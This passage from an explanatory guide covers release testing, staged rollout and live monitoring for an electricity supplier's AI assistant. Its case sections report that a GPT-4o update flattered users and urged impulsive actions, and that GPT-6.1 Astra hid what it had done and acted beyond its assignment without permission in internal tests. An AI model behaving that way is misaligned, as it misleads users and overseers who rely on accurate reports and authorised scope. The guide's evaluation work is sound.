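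In the earlier comparison, the new version gained five points, with an interval from −0.3 to +10.3. The interval includes zero, so the test does not show that the new version is better. But the lower end is well above −3, which is enough to show that the new version is not more than three points worse.

If the new version fixes 9 of the 200 cases in other languages and breaks 13, the estimated change is −2 points, with an interval from −6.6 to +2.6. The new version could be more than six points worse, so it has not met the margin. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.52), but that does not rule out a drop of this size.

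A rule that blocks a release only when tests show statistically significant harm rewards small, noisy tests, because they often miss real harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update whose harm was slightly over the allowed limit in one of 32 groups, with 512 cases per group. The update passed this rule 99.7% of the time, but passed a rule that required evidence that every group was within the limit only 2.6% of the time. The first rule would do better against a larger loss, because harm just over the limit is especially hard to detect.

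The stricter rule needs a lot of data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on real images of digits, it rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy, because the tests were too small. If the supplier's two versions are equally good and 10% of cases change between them, 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of meeting a margin of about 5.6 points (using a one-sided 95% limit). The same chance of meeting a three-point margin requires nearly 700 cases per group.

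## Deciding whether to release, and checking the decision in use

The electricity supplier now has results for two candidate versions of its assistant, A and B. It wrote, dated and signed its release rule before running the release tests.

### Writing the rule

Failing one check may be much worse than failing another, so the rule has to state what happens in each case. Kulkarni and colleagues describe three levels at Dropbox. Failing a yes-or-no check, such as whether an answer cites its sources, stops a change. Missing a numeric limit, such as a reply within five seconds in 95% of cases, blocks deployment. The team only tracks scores for tone and formatting over time on a dashboard.

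The supplier's rule also covers user groups and the live version:

| Condition | What a new version must show | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Missing payment plans | No test case in which the assistant announces a plan that isn't in the billing system | Nobody |
| Missed emergencies | At most 1 in 1,000, by the upper 95% limit | Nobody; staff handle power cuts until a version meets the limit |
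| Floor for each user group | A pass rate of at least 85%, by the lower 95% limit, on 200 cases | Director of customer service, for up to 30 days |
| Loss against the live version | A loss of no more than five percentage points in any group, by the 95% interval | Director of customer service, for up to 30 days |
| Operating limits | A reply within eight seconds in 95% of cases, and a cost of at most 20p per conversation | Head of operations, for up to 30 days |

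Good results elsewhere can't offset a failure on either of the first two conditions, but the condition on missed emergencies needs more test evidence than the one on payment plans. In live use, code reads each payment plan back from the billing system before the customer sees the reply, so it can catch a missing plan that the tests didn't reveal. Nothing can reliably catch a missed emergency in time, so the tests must show that the assistant rarely misses one. The supplier chose a limit of 1 in 1,000 because it estimates that its trained staff miss about that many.

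With 200 cases, a lower limit of 85% means at least 180 passes. Using the lower limit instead of the raw pass rate discourages small tests, since a version tested on only 30 cases would have to pass them all. But even with 200 cases, an assistant that truly passes 90% of a group's conversations would meet the 85% requirement only about 56% of the time. So the rule should state in advance whether a version that narrowly fails gets a second test, because a team that keeps drawing new cases until one set passes will eventually release almost any version.

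The five-point margin is looser than the supplier would like because it could allow 4,000 more failed conversations a month in English. The supplier accepts it for the offline test because a three-point margin would need nearly 700 cases per group, and relies on live comparisons to find smaller losses.

Suppose a version's replies took up to nine seconds, which is over the limit. The head of operations could allow this for 30 days. The record would give the limit, the size of the miss, the reason, who approved the exception, who objected, what the supplier will do to reduce the harm and when the exception ends. Nobody who has a launch date to meet should approve exceptions. If the supplier keeps granting the same exception, the limit is probably wrong, and the supplier should change it before the next round of tests.

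### Applying the rule to versions A and B

These are the two versions from the earlier comparison by user group. The supplier ran both, along with the live version, on the same 200 cases per group:

| | English | Other languages | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live version: passes | 185 | 172 | 170 |
| **Version A:** passes | 192 | 160 | 180 |
| Lower 95% limit | 92% | 74% | 85% |
| Change from live, in points | +3.5 (−0.5 to +7.5) | −6.0 (−11.1 to −0.9) | +5.0 (−0.3 to +10.3) |
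| **Version B:** passes | 186 | 184 | 188 |
| Lower 95% limit | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Change from live, in points | +0.5 (−3.5 to +4.5) | +6.0 (+0.9 to +11.1) | +9.0 (+3.8 to +14.2) |

Version A fails both the floor and the margin for customers writing in other languages. Testing more cases would probably not change this result, because the upper end of its interval (84.95%) is below 85%. Version A meets the floor for vulnerable customers, but one more failed case would put it below. Version B meets both conditions in every group. Neither version announced a missing payment plan, and both met the operating limits.

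The rule doesn't allow A's better weighted average, 93.3% against 92.9%, to make up for a group below its floor. The supplier could give A to customers writing in English and B to everyone else, which on these figures would mean 4,700 failures a month instead of 7,100 with B alone. But A's lead in English is only three points, too small for 200 cases to detect reliably. The supplier would also have to maintain two versions, and vulnerable customers it hadn't identified would get the version that is weaker for them. The supplier therefore chooses B for all three groups and asks the team to find out what A does better in English.

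Keeping the live version wouldn't be a safe choice either. Its lower limits are 81% for other languages and 79% for vulnerable customers, so it would fail the supplier's rule. Based on the test results, it also fails about 8,850 conversations a month, compared with 7,100 for B.

The remaining requirement is for emergencies. B gave the emergency number in all 300 cases that required it, but this only shows that its failure rate is below about 1%, and the limit is a tenth of that. Showing that B meets the limit would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. The supplier therefore releases B but sends the whole power-cut workflow to staff.

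The supplier can't transfer only the customers on its medical register, because the register is incomplete and B hasn't been shown to recognise the customers missing from it. Ordinary software can transfer a chat when the address is in an area with a known fault or a message mentions a power cut. Some customers will describe the problem in words the software doesn't recognise, so every chat also displays the emergency number. The supplier has to test this route too, including at night and during a storm, when hundreds of people may write within an hour.

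### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release rule covers only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can happen when a problem isn't measured. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

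The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before launch, the offline tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In OpenAI's small A/B test, which gave different users different versions, people seemed to like the new one. Some experts who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

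OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

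A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. It would have measured ratings, preferences and usage more precisely, but people often like being agreed with. The model had also trained on thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the trial may partly have reflected that training. The electricity supplier could make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on five-star ratings and then used five-star ratings to decide whether to release it.

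Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It now promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an opt-in early trial phase for some updates, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight.

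### How much an expert's doubt should count

The testers' doubts about this update turned out to be right, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have held it back, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar feelings about updates that caused no trouble. The testers also hadn't identified the problem, so holding back the update would have left the team with little idea of what to fix.

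Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers have doubts about 70% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 7 faulty ones and 27 good ones. An update they doubted would therefore have a 7 in 34 chance of being faulty, or 21%, which is about twice the usual risk. That is too low to justify cancelling the release, but it easily justifies a couple of days of investigation.

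The supplier could let any of its expert testers pause a release for two working days. The tester picks out conversations that feel wrong and describes the problem as well as they can. Another reviewer then reads 20 pairs of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and picks the answer in each pair that has more of the problem. If the versions were equally good, there would be only about a 2% chance of the reviewer picking the new one 15 or more times. If the reviewer does pick it that often, the team should write a proper check for the problem and hold the release until the new version passes. If the reviewer can't tell the versions apart, the team can record the tester's doubt and continue the release.

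If a tester can describe how someone might be seriously hurt, the team should allow more than two days to investigate and hold the release, or at least the workflow concerned, until it has an answer. After about a dozen releases, the supplier can check its records to see how often the doubts were justified and replace the invented percentages above with its own.

### A release withheld in 2026

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives more detail from a Wall Street Journal report. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it tried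 to hide what it had or hadn't done and took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI withheld a more capable model because it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The supplier's fourth condition is meant to block a release for the same reason, a loss against the current version. An assistant that creates a payment plan before the customer agrees has likewise exceeded its authority, and one that tells the customer about a plan that doesn't exist has misreported its actions.

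In 2025, OpenAI's deception tests mostly couldn't stop a launch, so the decision suggests that the company has kept its promise. Gangwar's report doesn't give the scores or a threshold, or state whether OpenAI had set a threshold before testing.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An electricity assistant is much less dangerous, but the same concern about self-interest is a good reason to let a debt charity or a group representing medically dependent customers comment on the supplier's rule before the tests.

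### Releasing in stages

The offline results justify trying B with customers. GitHub similarly used offline results to justify an online experiment. The supplier releases B in four stages.

First, B runs beside the live version for a week or two. It receives copies of real messages and drafts replies that no customer sees, with its tools connected to substitutes that change nothing. This shows how B handles real wording, slow systems and heavy traffic. Like a replayed chat, it can't show how a whole conversation with B would go, because customers are answering the live version.

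Next, the supplier gives B to a randomly chosen 5% of customers. It assigns versions by customer, not by conversation, so that a customer who returns the next day to finish a payment plan gets the same version. If few serious problems appear, the supplier raises the share to 50%, which gives the most precise comparison of the two versions. Finally, it gives B to everyone but keeps the old version ready in case it needs to switch back.

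A small share protects customers but provides little evidence about the smaller groups. This table shows roughly how long the supplier would need for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point rise in the failure rate, if it could score every conversation correctly:

| Group | Conversations a month at 5% | Time needed at 5% | Time needed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,000 | 2 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
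| Other languages | 750 | Nearly 4 months | 3 weeks |
| Vulnerable | 250 | About a year | 2 months |

The 5% stage is therefore for finding large faults. A team that moved on after two weeks without problems would know a fair amount about customers who write in English but very little about vulnerable customers. Experts should at first read every conversation with vulnerable customers, which is only about 60 a week.

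The supplier writes its stop conditions before the first customer sees B. It returns to the old version if

- the assistant tells even one customer about a plan that doesn't exist, shows anyone another customer's account, or fails to give the emergency number to somebody who needs it;
- at least 8 of the first 60 conversations with vulnerable customers fail, which would happen about 3% of the time if the true failure rate were 6%, and about 93% of the time if it were 20%;
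- customers using B phone the call centre within a day clearly more often than those using the old version; or
- replies become slower or more expensive than the operating limits allow.

Checking the results every day makes false alarms more likely. If the versions are equally good and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level on ten evenly spaced occasions, it has about a 19% chance of getting a false alarm at least once. That is tolerable for a stop condition, since returning to the old version unnecessarily does little harm. But the team shouldn't declare B better until the date it set in advance.

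The supplier should rehearse switching back to the previous version. It should store the model, system prompt, retrieval settings and tools together as one version and restore them all together. Restoring only the old model would leave it running with the new prompt, a combination the supplier had no plan to release. Someone must also have the authority to make the switch at any hour. Payment plans that B has already created will remain after the switch, so staff need a list of them to check.

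### What not to try out on customers

A stop condition takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Relying on one may be acceptable for an error that is easy to correct, such as a misquoted tariff, but not when the harm would be severe or permanent, or when customers would unknowingly bear a risk that the supplier could have studied another way.

The supplier should therefore never leave medically dependent customers alone with the assistant during a power cut to measure how often it misses them. It also shouldn't remove the identity check for half its customers to see whether chats get shorter, or test how many people miss a payment by offering them instalments they probably can't afford. It should run attacks only on test accounts. It can still compare two clear explanations of the same affordable plan.

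To collect the missing evidence about emergencies safely, staff can answer every power-cut chat and mark the emergencies, while B drafts a first reply that nobody sees. Code then checks whether the draft contains the emergency number. Running B unseen can't follow a whole conversation, but that doesn't matter here because the number has to appear in the first reply.

After six months, the supplier would have the 3,000 cases it needs. If B missed none of them, the supplier could consider letting it answer. If it missed one, the supplier would need about 4,700 in total, which would take more than nine months, and changing B to fix the failure would restart the count.

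### Faults that users noticed first

Tests and staged releases can both miss a fault that customers notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains how three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made answers worse that August and September. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the software that chooses each next word discard the most likely one.

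Anthropic's usual process includes benchmarks, safety tests, manual checks and an initial release to a small group. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Anthropic investigated only when the complaints persisted and grew later that month. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody immediately connected a jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change.

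An average can easily miss such a fault. If 0.8% of the electricity supplier's conversations went to a faulty server and failed 30 percentage points more often there, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.24 points. A test with 600 cases couldn't detect that drop, and if the test ran on its own server, it wouldn't include the fault. Yet the affected customers might have trouble repeatedly. At Anthropic, a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming agent, had at least one misrouted message. The supplier should therefore count customers with repeated failures and compare results by server as well as by user group.

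Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on its live systems. In spring 2026, users were still noticing problems before the tests did. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) described another set of overlapping faults. These faults came from changes to the Claude Code product, so they don't show that the earlier remedies had failed.

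Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On March 4, it reduced how long the model thought by default. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster replies, but users said they preferred the better results.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.
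- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no loss, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public, run broad tests for every change to the system prompt, and give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial and a gradual release. Given the March bug, the supplier should add hour-long pauses to some of its test cases. Its simulated customers always reply within seconds, while a real one may leave the chat to look for a bank card and come back an hour later.

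### Comparing the harness with live results

The release tests predicted a pass rate for each user group. After B has been live for a month, the supplier can check those predictions by having experts read 200 random conversations from each group:

| Group | Offline passes, out of 200 | Live passes, out of 200 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 186 | 183 | 1.5 (−3.7 to 6.7) |
| Other languages | 184 | 162 | 11.0 (4.4 to 17.6) |
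| Vulnerable | 188 | 185 | 1.5 (−3.4 to 6.4) |

The predictions for the English and vulnerable groups held up, as far as 200 conversations can show. The prediction for other languages was clearly too high, and B's lower limit in live use, 75%, would fail the release rule. The director now has to decide whether to return this group to the old version, which also failed the rule, or send more of the group's conversations to staff until the team finds the fault.

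To look for the cause, the team recreates the 38 failed conversations as test cases and runs them on B. If most fail again, B has a weakness that the original cases didn't cover. For example, the better assistant may have attracted customers who used to phone and who mix two languages in one message. If most pass, the test environment may be easier than the live one, or B may have changed since the test. The experts should also mark some of the old test conversations, because a stricter standard could look like a drop.

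The supplier also needs warnings between these monthly checks. Dropbox continuously scores a sample of live traffic with the same measures as its offline tests, and Kulkarni and colleagues describe dashboards that show the results over one, six and 24 hours. A sudden drop triggers an alert and can lead to an immediate return to the old version. The scoring runs separately from the reply, so customers don't wait for it. The electricity supplier would need longer periods for some groups. For example, it has only about seven conversations an hour with vulnerable customers, too few for an hourly pass rate to mean much.

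The supplier should also record whether the version that did better offline did better with customers. One release isn't enough to judge the harness by, but if offline and customer results differ on which version is better over several releases, the harness is a poor guide to which version to choose, even if its average pass rates look about right.

### Adding, retiring and protecting cases

When a serious failure reaches a customer, the team should find out why the harness missed it. If the harness had no similar case, the team writes one. If it had one and B passed, the scorer may be wrong, or B may fail that case only sometimes. If B failed the case and the supplier released it anyway, the problem is in the release rule or an exception to it. At Dropbox, low-scoring live answers revealed failures that synthetic cases had often missed, including rare file formats and prompts that the software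 had cut short.

The team can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure it hasn't found. Suppose experts reading random conversations find 12 kinds, a separate review of complaints finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The complaints include half of the kinds the experts found. If the two searches are independent, the complaints should also include about half of all kinds, which gives a total of about 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The team has found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are better at finding common, obvious failures.

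Cases also go out of date. If the supplier extends its longest payment plan from 12 months to 18, a case written for the old policy will mark a correct answer as wrong, and the team may change the assistant to give the outdated answer. Each case should therefore list the policy documents it depends on, so that software can flag the case for review when one of them changes.

The 600 random cases need different upkeep because they have to resemble current traffic. Every three months, the supplier could replace a randomly chosen quarter of them with recent conversations. It shouldn't remove cases just because every version passes them. Easy requests are part of the traffic, and without them the estimated pass rate would be too low.

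Even with fresh cases, a team can start trying to raise the score instead of serving the customer, especially if managers tie bonuses to the score. The warning sign is a pass rate that rises on the development cases but not on the held-back cases or in live conversations. If it rises from 88% to 96% in six months on the development cases while the other two stay at about 91%, the team has mostly tuned the product to the development cases. The supplier can make this less likely by having someone outside the team run the held-back cases, recording every run and limiting the number of runs per version.
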